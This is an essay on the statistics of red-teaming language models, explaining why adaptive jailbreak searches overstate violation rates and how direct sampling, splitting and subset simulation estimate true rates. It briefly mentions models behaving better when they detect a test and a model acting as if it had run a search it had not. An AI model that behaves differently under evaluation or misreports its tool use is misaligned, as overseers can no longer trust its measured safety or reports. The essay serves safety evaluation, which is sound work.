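# Estimating a language model's true violation rate from red-teaming searches that expand only failures

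## Why failures counted in an adaptive search are not a failure rate

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. For a language model, testers write prompts that might draw out a response the developer wants to prevent, such as abuse or someone's private data, and record which prompts work. People used to write nearly all of these prompts by hand. Programs now write many of them, and a program can try thousands, basing its next attempts on the ones that came close. This method is very good at finding failures, but it makes the number of failures hard to interpret. If 600 of 3,000 prompts succeed, that doesn't show that the model fails one time in five, or even one time in five hundred, in normal use.

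Physicists and structural engineers have long faced a similar problem in estimating how often particles get through a shield or buildings collapse, because both events are rare. Their methods, splitting and subset simulation, estimate a probability from a search that concentrates on near-failures, provided the search follows certain rules.

The *target model* is the model under test. A *judge*, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, reads each response and gives it a *severity score* for how close it comes to something forbidden. A response that scores at or above a final threshold is a *violation*. If the wording of the prompt caused the violation, it is also a *jailbreak*. The *violation rate*, p, is the probability that a prompt drawn from a stated distribution, the *reference distribution*, produces a violation. Choosing that distribution is a separate problem.

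### One round of the search, and then three

In each round, the program sends a batch of prompts to the target model and the judge scores the responses. The program keeps the prompts that produced a violation or came near one and discards the rest. It copies the remaining prompts until the batch is full again, then makes the next batch by changing the copies slightly, perhaps by swapping words or by asking another language model for a variation. Similar published methods include the question generators in Perez, Huang and colleagues' *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), which learned from questions that had already worked. Three more appeared in 2023, namely GCG, which edits a string of tokens step by step, and PAIR and TAP, in which an attacking model revises its own prompts. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that attack generators of this sort show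 whether someone can jailbreak a model, but not how likely a jailbreak is.

A toy population shows how far the share of failures in an adaptive search can be from the true violation rate. Suppose every prompt has a severity score of 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001, and that a 3 is a violation. The true violation rate is 0.1%. An evaluator draws 1,000 prompts and gets, on average, one violation. For the second round, the search program keeps the prompts that scored 1 or more, about 100 of them, and copies each ten times. Its mutator raises the score of half the copies by one and leaves the other half unchanged (a 3 stays a 3). For the third round, the program keeps only prompts that scored 2 or more, refills the batch and mutates again.

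| Round | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 (violation) | Violations as a share of prompts tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0 | 450 | 495 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 450 | 550 | 55% |

Across all rounds, the search found 606 violations in 3,000 prompts. This *pooled failure fraction* is 20.2%, about 200 times the true rate. Each count in the table is correct, but the denominator includes 2,000 prompts descended from prompts that had already done well in the search, and ordinary draws from the population almost never look like them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that automated red teaming shifts the distribution toward prompts that elicit failures, so its results can no longer be read as probabilities.

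The inflation varies with the search's design, so pooled fractions may not even rank models reliably. In the toy example, the target model stays the same, but the pooled fraction drops to 7% if the mutator raises one copy in ten instead of half, and climbs to 37% if it raises every copy. With the original mutator, a fourth round that expands only violations takes the fraction to 40%.

The same search can produce the same pooled fraction for a much safer model. If each non-zero score is ten times rarer, p is 0.01%. Once the program has discarded the zeros, the survivors have the same mix of scores as before, so rounds two and three come out the same and the pooled fraction is again 20.2%. The improvement does show in the share of the first batch that survives the first cut, which falls from 10% to 1%. The pooled count discards that share, while splitting builds its estimate from such shares.

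### The same effect on real models

Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot built on a 280-billion-parameter model, using a second language model to write questions and a classifier to flag offensive replies. Plain generation produced half a million questions, 3.7% of which drew an offensive reply. The researchers then reused those results in other methods. In one, they put earlier questions into the generator's prompt as examples, choosing each with a weight of e^(10r), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with r near 1 was therefore about 22,000 times more likely to be chosen than one with r near 0. In another, they trained the generator by reinforcement learning to maximise offensiveness, and the rate rose above 40% for the same, unchanged chatbot.

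*No Offense Taken* (2023), a later study in the same style, shows an even wider spread. Its rate of offensive replies is 1.67% for plain generation and 68.91% for the most heavily optimised generator. Reinforcement learning alone does not explain the gap. It produced a rate of only 4.15% when it started from a generator fine-tuned on the plain questions, and reached 68.91% when it started from a generator that already had a rate of 42.05%.

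Even a much milder kind of selection breaks the link with ordinary use. OpenAI keeps sets of real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set the failure rates on those prompts beside the rates in ChatGPT traffic. Nobody searched adaptively here; the evaluators simply picked prompts with a bad record. For GPT-5.4 the comparison looks like this:

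| Category | Failures on selected prompts | Failures per 100,000 turns of real traffic | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |

The ratio varies twentyfold, so no single factor converts one column into the other. Sexual content was the most common of the three failures in real use but the least common on the selected prompts. The two rates can also move in opposite directions over time. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the rate of "violent wrongdoing" fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns in real traffic but rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the selected prompts.

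### When the search expands only violations

In the toy example, the program raised its threshold from a score of 1 to a score of 2. Some searches keep the same threshold throughout. They find a full violation, make variations on it, keep the variations that also violate, and repeat. A short calculation shows that only the first batch is evidence about p, however many violations the search collects afterwards.

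Let the first batch, generation 0, contain N independent draws from the reference distribution, and let every violation have R mutated children. Call a draw X₀, a child of it X₁, a child of that child X₂, and so on. Each original draw could have Rᵏ descendants in generation k, but a descendant exists only if all its ancestors violated. The expected number of violations in generation k is therefore

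N × Rᵏ × P(X₀, X₁, …, Xₖ all violate) = N × Rᵏ × p × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ,

where qᵢ is the probability that a child in generation i violates, given that its whole line of ancestors did. For k = 0 the formula reduces to Np, the ordinary count. In later generations the new information is all about the q's. Dividing a count by N × Rᵏ does produce an honest probability, but it is the probability that a whole chain of mutations fails, which is a different quantity from p.

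The q's measure how tightly violations cluster under one particular mutator, and violations can cluster tightly even when they are rare. Suppose target A violates on 1% of prompts, but the violations are so scattered that only 5% of variations on a violating prompt also violate. Target B violates on 0.01% of prompts, all in one narrow topic where 90% of variations also violate. Each search starts with 10,000 draws, gives every violation ten children, and runs for four further generations. The expected totals are about 194 violations in 11,875 prompts for A, or 1.6%, and 7,381 in 18,200 for B, or 41%. B's pooled fraction is about 25 times A's, although its true violation rate is one-hundredth of A's. If q stays constant and R × q exceeds 1, so that each violation has more than one violating child on average, the expected pooled fraction moves toward q with further generations, whatever the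 value of p.

Clustering this strong does happen. In the reinforcement-learning run where Perez and colleagues got offensive replies more than 40% of the time, 78% of the questions contained the same word, because the generator was repeating one pattern that had worked.

Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, had already described this bias, under the name adaptive bias, in fuzzers, which are programs that feed software large numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. When a fuzzer generates new inputs from its earlier successes, its trials are no longer independent draws from one distribution, so the standard statistics do not apply. Böhme suggests ecology as a model. Ecologists surveying a patchy species use adaptive cluster sampling, in which they inspect random plots and, wherever they find the species, inspect the neighbouring plots as well. The raw average over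 all inspected plots is too high because the survey adds plots where the species is more likely to be. One correction, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, weights each observation by the inverse of its chance of entering the sample, but an ordinary prompt search offers no way to compute that chance.

The statistician Steven Thompson proposed another correction in 1990. *Better understanding of the multivariate hypergeometric distribution* (2021) explains that the population divides into networks, where picking any one plot leads the surveyor to all the others in its network. The estimate uses only the plots from the initial random draw, but gives each one the average value of its network. This helps when the values are counts of animals, which differ from plot to plot. But if the value is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and only violations lead to further sampling, every member of a violating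 network has the value 1. The network average is then also 1, so the further sampling adds nothing and the estimate is just the share of violations in the initial draw.

### Direct sampling

The plain alternative is *direct sampling*: draw N prompts independently from the reference distribution, count the violations and divide by N. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, give the standard results. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is exactly p, and its variance is p(1 − p)/N. Its relative error, the standard deviation divided by p, is then

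√((1 − p)/(Np)), or about 1/√(Np) when p is small.

The relative error depends only on Np, the expected number of violations. It is 10% when Np is 100 and 100% when Np is one. The number of clusters the violations form and the length of the prompts do not affect it. Beck and Zuev regard this independence from the shape of the failure region as the method's main strength.

Direct sampling needs many prompts when violations are rare. At the toy example's rate of 0.1%, a relative error of 10% takes 100,000 prompts. For a rate of one in 100,000, Wang and colleagues put the requirement at around ten million. If the evaluator in the toy example had used all 3,000 prompts for direct sampling, they would have expected to find three violations, and the estimate would have had a relative error of 58%. That error is large, but it comes from chance and shrinks with more prompts. The adaptive search's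 estimate was off by a factor of 200, and larger batches would only have reduced the random variation around the wrong value.

Direct sampling often finds no violations. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing none in N draws is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. This is the basis of the "rule of three", which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives for medical trials with more than 30 participants: if none of N participants has the event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/N. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the underlying bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety benchmarks. An evaluator who wants at most a 5% chance of passing a model that fails 1% of the time needs 299 prompts with no violations. For a failure rate of one in 100,000, the same standard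 requires about 300,000.

In an adaptive search, the rule of three applies only to the first batch. If the true violation rate p is 0.1%, a first batch of 1,000 draws contains no violations about 37% of the time. When that happens, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.3%. The program will still report hundreds of violations by the end of round three, but they do not contradict that limit because the later rounds do not sample at random from the original distribution.

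Williams and colleagues use direct sampling at the scale of a large developer. They take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off at a user's message, have the new model write the next response, and count the violations. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the method could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, off by a factor of 21, was for the model using its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The paper attributes this error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Direct sampling is guaranteed to give an unbiased estimate only for the distribution the samples come from.

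### What an attack success rate counts

Most red-teaming papers report an *attack success rate* rather than a violation rate or a pooled failure fraction. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that the term covers several incompatible quantities. It usually means the share of attack *goals* achieved in at least one attempt, where a goal is a request for something harmful, such as instructions for a phishing site. The number of attempts per goal varies between papers.

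In a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat, generation exploitation had a success rate of 0.89 and GCG had 0.31. For GCG, the experimenters optimised a suffix over 500 steps and then judged a single response. For generation exploitation, they sampled eight responses under each of 49 decoding settings, used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392, and judged that one. The 0.89 is therefore roughly the chance that at least one of 392 tries works, while the 0.31 is the chance that one try works. If a single response violates with probability p₀, at least one of K responses does so with probability 1 − (1 − p₀)ᴷ. When p₀ is 1% and K is 392, this probability is 98%.

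A best-of-K figure also depends on how the failures spread across prompts, which a one-shot average doesn't show. A model that always fails on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest has a one-shot rate of 0.2, and so does a model that fails a fifth of the time on every prompt. Over 49 tries, the first still scores 0.2, while the second scores almost 1. Chouldechova and colleagues found a less extreme version of this when they reran the decoding experiment. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 under nearly all settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose with the sampling temperature (which controls how random the responses are), because more prompts moved from a negligible chance of failure to a small one. They also took the unaltered requests from another study, sampled 50 responses to each from Llama 2 7B Chat at high temperature, and got a success rate of 0.83 without a jailbreak. The best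 of that study's 17 jailbreak methods had scored 0.88 on the same model, though with a somewhat different judge.

Kaur adds a reason for caution that applies even if every attempt is recorded correctly. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and equally often against acceptable ones can't help an evaluator tell which kind of model they have. The evidence is the difference between the two rates, and a success rate on its own is only one of them.

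The judge's errors also distort the measured rate. If the judge catches a fraction TPR of true violations and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of harmless responses, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected one-shot rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true rate. In their example, two models both have α = 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but it makes a different mix of errors on each, so the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. When violations are rare, the second term dominates, and direct sampling does not remove it. With a true rate of 0.1%, a judge that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses gives a measured rate of about 1.1%, and roughly eleven in every twelve flagged responses are harmless.

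## Which probability is being estimated

A violation involves a prompt and a response, either of which can be random. Researchers use "jailbreak probability" for at least four quantities, depending on what they hold fixed and how many tries they allow.

Let v(x) be the probability that a single response to the prompt x is a violation when the target model uses its usual sampling settings.

- The *deterministic rate* is the share of prompts from the reference distribution that draw a violation when the model always takes the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). This setting is called greedy decoding. Each prompt then has only one response, so all the chance lies in the draw of the prompt.
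- The *per-prompt rate* is v(x) for one fixed prompt. Here all the chance lies in the response.
- The violation rate, p, is the average of v(x) over the reference distribution. Prompt and response both vary.
- The *n-attempt rate* is the chance of at least one violation in n tries. For someone who draws one prompt and sends it n times, it is the average of 1 − (1 − v(x))ⁿ over the reference distribution. For someone who draws a new prompt each time, it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never smaller.

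Suppose the reference distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely prompts. Two of them produce a violation under greedy decoding and do so half the time under ordinary sampling. Another 100 produce no violation under greedy decoding but produce one 2% of the time under sampling. The remaining 898 are always safe.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Deterministic rate | 0.2% |
| Per-prompt rate | 50%, 2% or 0%, depending on the prompt |
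| Violation rate | 0.3% |
| At least one violation in 100 tries, same prompt each time | 8.9% |
| At least one violation in 100 tries, new prompt each time | 26% |

An evaluator who used greedy decoding would record the 100 middling prompts as safe, although they account for two-thirds of the violation rate. Anyone who sends one of these prompts 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one violation.

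Real models also differ in ways that greedy decoding doesn't show. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, studied four open models that all had a greedy success rate of 0% on 100 harmful requests. For each request, they built a tree of the model's likeliest continuations and added up the probabilities of those that an automatic judge called harmful. The result was 0.004 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.211 for Mistral 7B, a fifty-fold difference. The tree discards unlikely continuations, so the full probabilities could be higher.

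A simpler way to measure v(x) is to send the same prompt many times and count the violations. Broadwater (2026) does this in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* and points out that benchmarks typically take only one to three responses per prompt. If a prompt produces violations at a rate of 2%, three responses would include at least one violation only about 6% of the time. Broadwater treats the responses as independent trials but warns that shared server conditions could correlate them, which would make the error bars too narrow.

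Attackers can also vary the prompt and repeat each variant. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) gives the probability of at least one violation across N random variants with M responses to each. For one starting prompt, this probability is 1 − Aᴺ, where A is the average of (1 − v)ᴹ over the variants. The overall probability is the average of this value over starting prompts. Extrapolating from a few attempts to very many is harder and has its own methods.

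### Choosing the reference distribution

Splitting, subset simulation and direct sampling all take the reference distribution as an input. Any of them can return an accurate p for a distribution that doesn't resemble how anyone uses the model, and the mismatch won't be visible in the output. In the example above, if users sent the two worst prompts ten times as often, p would rise from 0.3% to about 1.2% with no change to the model. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want evaluators to state a threat model in three parts: what counts as success, a probability distribution over the attacker's goals, and the conditions the attacker works under, such as available resources and information.

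Logged traffic is a natural choice for the prompt distribution because it consists of things people really asked. However, it excludes users whose data the developer isn't allowed to use, includes only conversations with earlier models, and contains few examples of anything rare. A developer can simulate users instead of replaying logs, but then the estimate depends on how well the simulator reproduces unusual users.

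A prompt generator, a program that produces random prompts by a fixed recipe, solves some of these problems. Anyone can rerun it and draw as many prompts as they like, without using private data. But nothing guarantees that its prompts resemble those in real use. Eshra and colleagues, who pair such a generator with greedy decoding, describe their probabilities as controlled reference measures and warn against reading them as deployment rates.

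Artificial prompts can also change the model's behaviour. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of each conventional test suite as tests. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, an artificial reference distribution will make it look safer than it is.

Neither ordinary traffic nor a generic generator says much about people who are trying to break the model. A mixture brings them in explicitly. If a share η of prompts comes from attackers, then

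p = (1 − η) × p_ordinary + η × p_attack.

The η in the formula is hard to know. It has to be the attackers' share of prompts, which can be much larger than their share of users. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker and each attacker sends 50 times as many prompts as any other user, attackers send nearly 5% of all prompts.

Whether the ordinary term can be dropped depends on the violation. Wang and colleagues drop it, assuming that benign users contribute almost nothing. If η is 0.1% and attacks work 10% of the time, attackers contribute 10 violations per 100,000 prompts. GPT-5.4's harassment rate in ChatGPT traffic was about six times that. Some of those violations may have come from attackers too, but the difference is large enough to make the assumption unsafe as a general rule. An evaluator can avoid guessing η by reporting p_ordinary and p_attack separately, so that readers can try their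 own values of η.

Even a correct mixture goes out of date, because attackers learn which prompts work. Suppose attacks on a new model succeed 1% of the time, until someone publishes a prompt that succeeds half the time and every attacker adopts it. With η still at 0.1%, the attackers' contribution rises from 1 to 50 violations per 100,000 prompts, although the model hasn't changed. If the developer then blocks that prompt, the rate falls until someone finds another. A safer model may also attract more persistent attackers. The real-world rate therefore depends partly on how attackers respond to the model, so past traffic can't fully predict it.

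Kapoor and colleagues handle this by reporting susceptibility as a function of effort. They take the highest probability of a harmful response among the prompts an attacker finds within q queries. This doesn't require guessing how many attackers exist, but it describes only the worst prompt found, so it can't be used to estimate how many violations to expect in use.

### How well logged traffic predicts the rate

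Deployment simulation replays old conversations with a new model. It is the most direct published test of logged traffic as a reference distribution. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

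GPT-5 Thinking graded the final response in each conversation, using the same instructions before and after release. This makes the forecasts easy to check, but a forecast can match its outcome even when both reflect the same grading mistakes.

When the real rate for a category of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulations predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's sets of prompts with a bad record predicted it correctly in 7.

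Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared the simulation with a naive forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They fixed the final forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better than the naive forecast's, so the study's main preregistered hypothesis failed. Many rates had barely changed, which favours a forecast of no change. Where a rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 categories.

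The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to separate the effects of new user behaviour from those of an imperfect simulation. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Gradual changes in what users sent between neighbouring releases therefore caused limited error, but a new kind of product or a widely shared jailbreak could shift the traffic much further.

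The method still cannot reliably measure very rare behaviour. The GPT-5.4 forecast took its prompts from a sample of about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, so behaviour at the method's limit of one in 200,000 messages would appear about once. Williams and colleagues say that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. A service with 100 million conversations a day would still produce ten such failures daily. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance, and splitting has the same purpose.

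Outsiders cannot replay private logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute. They used WildChat, which contains a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. For three recent OpenAI models, the rates estimated from WildChat were on average within a factor of about three of the real ones. Errors were about 37 times larger in six categories connected with agentic work, where a model uses tools over many steps, than in the other categories. This is unsurprising, because two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting.

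### Whether there is a real-world rate to find

A more basic objection is that it is doubtful any stable distribution underlies the "real-world violation rate". In the logs that Williams and colleagues examined, the typical category varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between neighbouring models, although changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) may explain some of this. Attackers also adapt over time. If there isn't a stable distribution, an estimate such as one in 100,000 doesn't correspond to any fixed quantity, however precise it is.

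The usual reply is that models can still be compared when the world changes. Laboratories test cars' fuel consumption on a standard driving cycle that no driver follows exactly, and buyers can still compare cars. Likewise, Eshra and colleagues hold their prompt generator fixed so that differences between models can't come from differences in the prompts. A developer can do the same to check whether a new version is worse than the previous one.

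I would accept the reply for that limited purpose, but the ranking may not carry over to other prompts.<br>

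## How splitting turns nested failure counts into a probability

Splitting replaces the measurement of a tiny violation rate with several easier measurements. The evaluator first estimates how often prompts exceed a modest severity score, then how often those prompts also exceed a higher one, and so on up to the final threshold. Multiplying these shares gives an estimate of the violation rate, p.

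### Where the method comes from

Kahn and Harris described splitting in 1951 for simulations of particles moving through matter. Physicists wanted to know how much radiation gets through a shield, but in a faithful simulation nearly all the computing time goes to particles that never come close to getting through. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) reproduces the original rule. When a particle crosses into a more important region, the program replaces it with two particles, gives each half the weight and follows them independently.

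Kahn and Mann's *Monte Carlo* (1957) credits the idea to John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam and explains it by finding the probability that two dice total three. The dice are tossed one at a time, and the second is tossed only if the first shows one or two. A third of first tosses meet that condition, and a sixth of those lead to a total of three, so the probability is 1/3 × 1/6, or 1/18. In larger problems, the program copies the promising samples. It also drops some of the unpromising ones at random and gives extra weight to those it keeps, a method known as Russian roulette.

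Engineers working on queues and telephone networks reinvented the method in 1991 under the name RESTART. *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) also mentions a study of how often aircraft that maintain their own separation would come too close to each other. Au and Beck (2001) introduced a version for structural engineers in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* and tried it on a model of a five-storey building in an earthquake. In *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation*, Cérou and Guyader (2007) let the program choose the levels for random paths as it ran, and proved that the estimate converges to the true probability in the one-dimensional case.

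### The severity score as a performance function

Engineers start from a *performance function*, which turns each simulated outcome into a number that measures how close the system came to failing. In the earthquake problem, the random input is the ground motion, and a computer model calculates how the building moves. The performance function might be the largest sideways movement of any storey, and the building counts as failing if that movement exceeds some limit.

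For a language model, the prompt takes the place of the ground motion, the target model takes the place of the building, and the severity score is the performance function. Many papers use an equivalent definition with the sign flipped. Eshra and colleagues, for example, subtract the severity from the threshold, so a result of zero or less is a violation. Other fields call the performance function an importance function or a reaction coordinate.

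A severity score can be computed directly from the response instead of relying on a judge's opinion. Eshra and colleagues study responses that waste computing resources, and one of their scores is the number of tokens in the response, which counts as a violation at 20,000 tokens. Their other score measures repetition. They take the fraction of two-token sequences in the response that are distinct, do the same for sequences of three and four tokens, multiply the three fractions, and subtract the product from 1. The score is 0 for a response that never repeats itself and close to 1 for one that loops endlessly. The violation threshold is 0.99.

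When several things count as failure, the usual engineering solution, which Beck and Zuev give, is to divide each quantity by its own limit and take the largest result. A result above 1 means that at least one quantity has exceeded its limit. An evaluator with separate scores for harassment and privacy could combine them in the same way.

### Why the shares multiply to p

Let b₁ < b₂ < … < bₘ be a series of levels, with bₘ the final threshold, and let Eᵢ be the event that a response scores at least bᵢ. A response that reaches one level has also reached every lower level, so each event lies inside the one before it. In particular, Eₘ and Eₘ₋₁ both happen exactly when Eₘ happens. The definition of conditional probability then gives

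P(Eₘ) = P(Eₘ | Eₘ₋₁) × P(Eₘ₋₁).

The same step works for P(Eₘ₋₁), and so on down to the first level, which leaves

p = P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × … × P(Eₘ | Eₘ₋₁).

This is exact even if passing one level is not independent of passing another. In the four-score example, a tenth of all prompts score 1 or more, a tenth of those score 2 or more, and a tenth of those score 3. The product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, the true violation rate.

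Splitting helps because each factor is large enough to measure. A thousand draws from the prompts that scored at least 2 would contain a hundred violations on average, instead of one.

The identity fails if the events aren't nested. Suppose a response passes the first level if it is long and the final level if it reveals someone's address. A short response could reveal an address without passing the first level, and the product would leave it out. Using one score with rising thresholds keeps the events nested. The score also has to be graded, because a yes-or-no score has no levels between an ordinary response and a violation.

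The most demanding requirement is that the prompts used to estimate P(E₂ | E₁) must follow the reference distribution *restricted to level 1*. This is the mix that remains after drawing prompts from the reference distribution and discarding those that score below b₁. In the four-score example, 90% of that mix scores 1, 9% scores 2 and 1% scores 3.

The adaptive search in the toy example breaks this requirement. In both later batches, 55% of the prompts reached the next score, but the correct share was 10%. Multiplying the shares from that search gives 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 3%, which is closer to the true rate than the pooled failure fraction but still 30 times too high.

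If the mutations preserved the right mix, the same three batches would on average look like this:

| Population | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 (violation) | Share reaching the next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 900 | 90 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 100 | 0.1 |

Even here, pooling the three populations would give a misleading rate of 3.7% (111 violations among 3,000 entries). The correct estimate is the product of the last column, 0.1%.

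### Subset simulation, step by step

Subset simulation produces populations like those in the table and does not require the scores in advance. Beck and Zuev describe the algorithm for engineering models. For prompts, it works as follows.

1. Draw N prompts independently from the reference distribution, send them to the target model and score the responses.
2. Sort the prompts by score and set the first level so that the top tenth pass. Beck and Zuev place it halfway between the lowest score that passes and the highest that doesn't.
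3. Keep the top tenth and discard the rest.
4. Start a chain from each survivor and extend it by nine entries, which brings the population back to N. For each new entry, mutate the latest prompt in the chain, send the result to the target model and score the response. If the score is at or above the level, add the mutated prompt. If not, discard it and enter the latest prompt again.
5. Set the next level at the top tenth of the new population and repeat steps 3 and 4. Once at least a tenth of a population are violations, stop and count them.

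Each completed level contributes a factor of 0.1 by construction. After k completed levels, if V of the N entries in the last population are violations, the estimate is

0.1ᵏ × V/N.

In step 4, the program uses a model call to test a mutation and, if the mutation falls short, counts the old prompt a second time. An ordinary red-teaming search would instead discard the failed mutation and try again until one succeeded. Without the repeats, prompts surrounded by other high-scoring prompts would be overrepresented in the population, because their mutations succeed more often.

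A chain in which each entry depends only on the one before it is called a Markov chain, and using such chains to draw samples from a chosen distribution is called *Markov chain Monte Carlo*. Users often discard the first part of a chain because they started it at an arbitrary point. Subset simulation doesn't need to do this, because its chains start from the survivors, which already follow the restricted distribution. The mutations must then preserve that distribution. Mutations that do so are called *invariant mutations*, and an ordinary paraphrasing tool won't produce them by itself. If the target model's responses vary, each entry is a prompt together with the response it drew, and the program keeps the recorded score when it repeats an entry.

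Suppose N is 1,000 and the first batch contains no violations. The program sets level 1 at the score that the best 100 prompts reached, then makes 900 more calls to refill the population. It does the same at levels 2 and 3. In the population above level 3, 240 of the 1,000 entries are violations, so the program stops. The estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.00024,

or 24 violations per 100,000 prompts. The run took 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 model calls. If the evaluator had spent all 3,700 on direct sampling, they would have expected 0.9 violations and had a 41% chance of seeing none.

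Eshra and colleagues report a real run with almost the same numbers. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, used at least 6,000 tokens to answer a prompt from their generator. With N at 1,000, the three intermediate levels were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens. The estimate was 0.000233 after 3,700 calls, which implies 233 violations in the last population.

The levels give a developer a rough curve of how probability falls as severity rises, as well as the probability at its far end. Roughly one prompt in ten drew 492 tokens or more, one in a hundred drew 1,022 or more, and one in a thousand drew 2,243 or more.

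The number of populations grows slowly as violations become rarer. At one in a million, the same settings need about six populations and 5,500 calls, while direct sampling needs a million prompts to produce one violation on average. The estimate becomes less precise with each added level. The call counts also assume one mutation for each new entry. If each entry needed five mutations to move far enough from its parent, the 3,700 calls in the example would become 14,500. Bernard, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function*, make a similar point about engineering models that need a great deal of computation for each run, and choose a different method for them.

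Keeping the top tenth at each level is a convention. Beck and Zuev call 0.1 nearly optimal, and *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (2025) recommends it together with at least 1,000 samples per level. An evaluator can also fix the levels in advance, perhaps at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and multiply the shares that pass each one. Choosing the levels adaptively avoids having to guess them but can introduce a small bias. Cérou and Guyader quote a compromise from a doctoral thesis, which is to use about a tenth of the budget on a trial run, set the levels from it, and then keep them fixed.

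### Branching a conversation

Kahn and Harris's particles were still moving, so a program could copy one halfway through the shield and let each copy carry on, without mutating anything. A program can also copy a conversation partway through and continue each copy.

For this version, the reference distribution has to cover the opening message, the simulated user's replies, and the target model's random sampling. After every turn, the judge scores the conversation so far. The first time a conversation reaches level 1, the program replaces it with R copies that share the same transcript. It then continues each copy separately, with fresh random choices for both the user and the model, and splits a copy again when it reaches the next level. A conversation that ends without reaching the next level produces no more copies.

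Each split divides a conversation's weight by R. Suppose an evaluator starts 1,000 conversations and makes ten copies at each of two levels:

| Stage | Conversations continued | Conversations that reach the next level | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to level 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Level 1 to level 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 1/10 |
| Level 2 to violation | 1,000 | 100 | 1/100 |

The 100 violations have a combined weight of 1. Dividing that weight by the 1,000 starts gives an estimated violation rate of 0.001, which is also the product of the three pass rates.

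The weights are right because copying doesn't change how any single conversation behaves. Each start can produce up to R × R final conversations. Every turn in each of these potential conversations comes from the ordinary process, so each conversation has probability p of ending in a violation. The expected number of violations from n starts is therefore n × R² × p, and dividing by n × R² gives p.

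The same division doesn't recover p in a search that expands only violations, because each mutated prompt has to produce a new violation from the start, whereas a copied conversation keeps its history and continues from there.

Splitting only works if the continuations follow the reference distribution. If the program makes the simulated user more aggressive because the conversation reached level 1, the later turns no longer follow that distribution and the weights are wrong. The user can still escalate if escalation is part of the reference distribution from the start. The continuations also need some randomness, because with a scripted user and greedy decoding, all ten copies would be identical.

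Glasserman and colleagues show, for a simplified model, that the number of copies, R, should be about one divided by the probability of reaching the next level, so that on average one copy in each group reaches it. If a fifth of the conversations pass each level and the program makes ten copies of each, the population doubles at every stage and is about 1,000 times larger after ten levels. If only a twentieth pass, the population halves at every stage and probably dies out.

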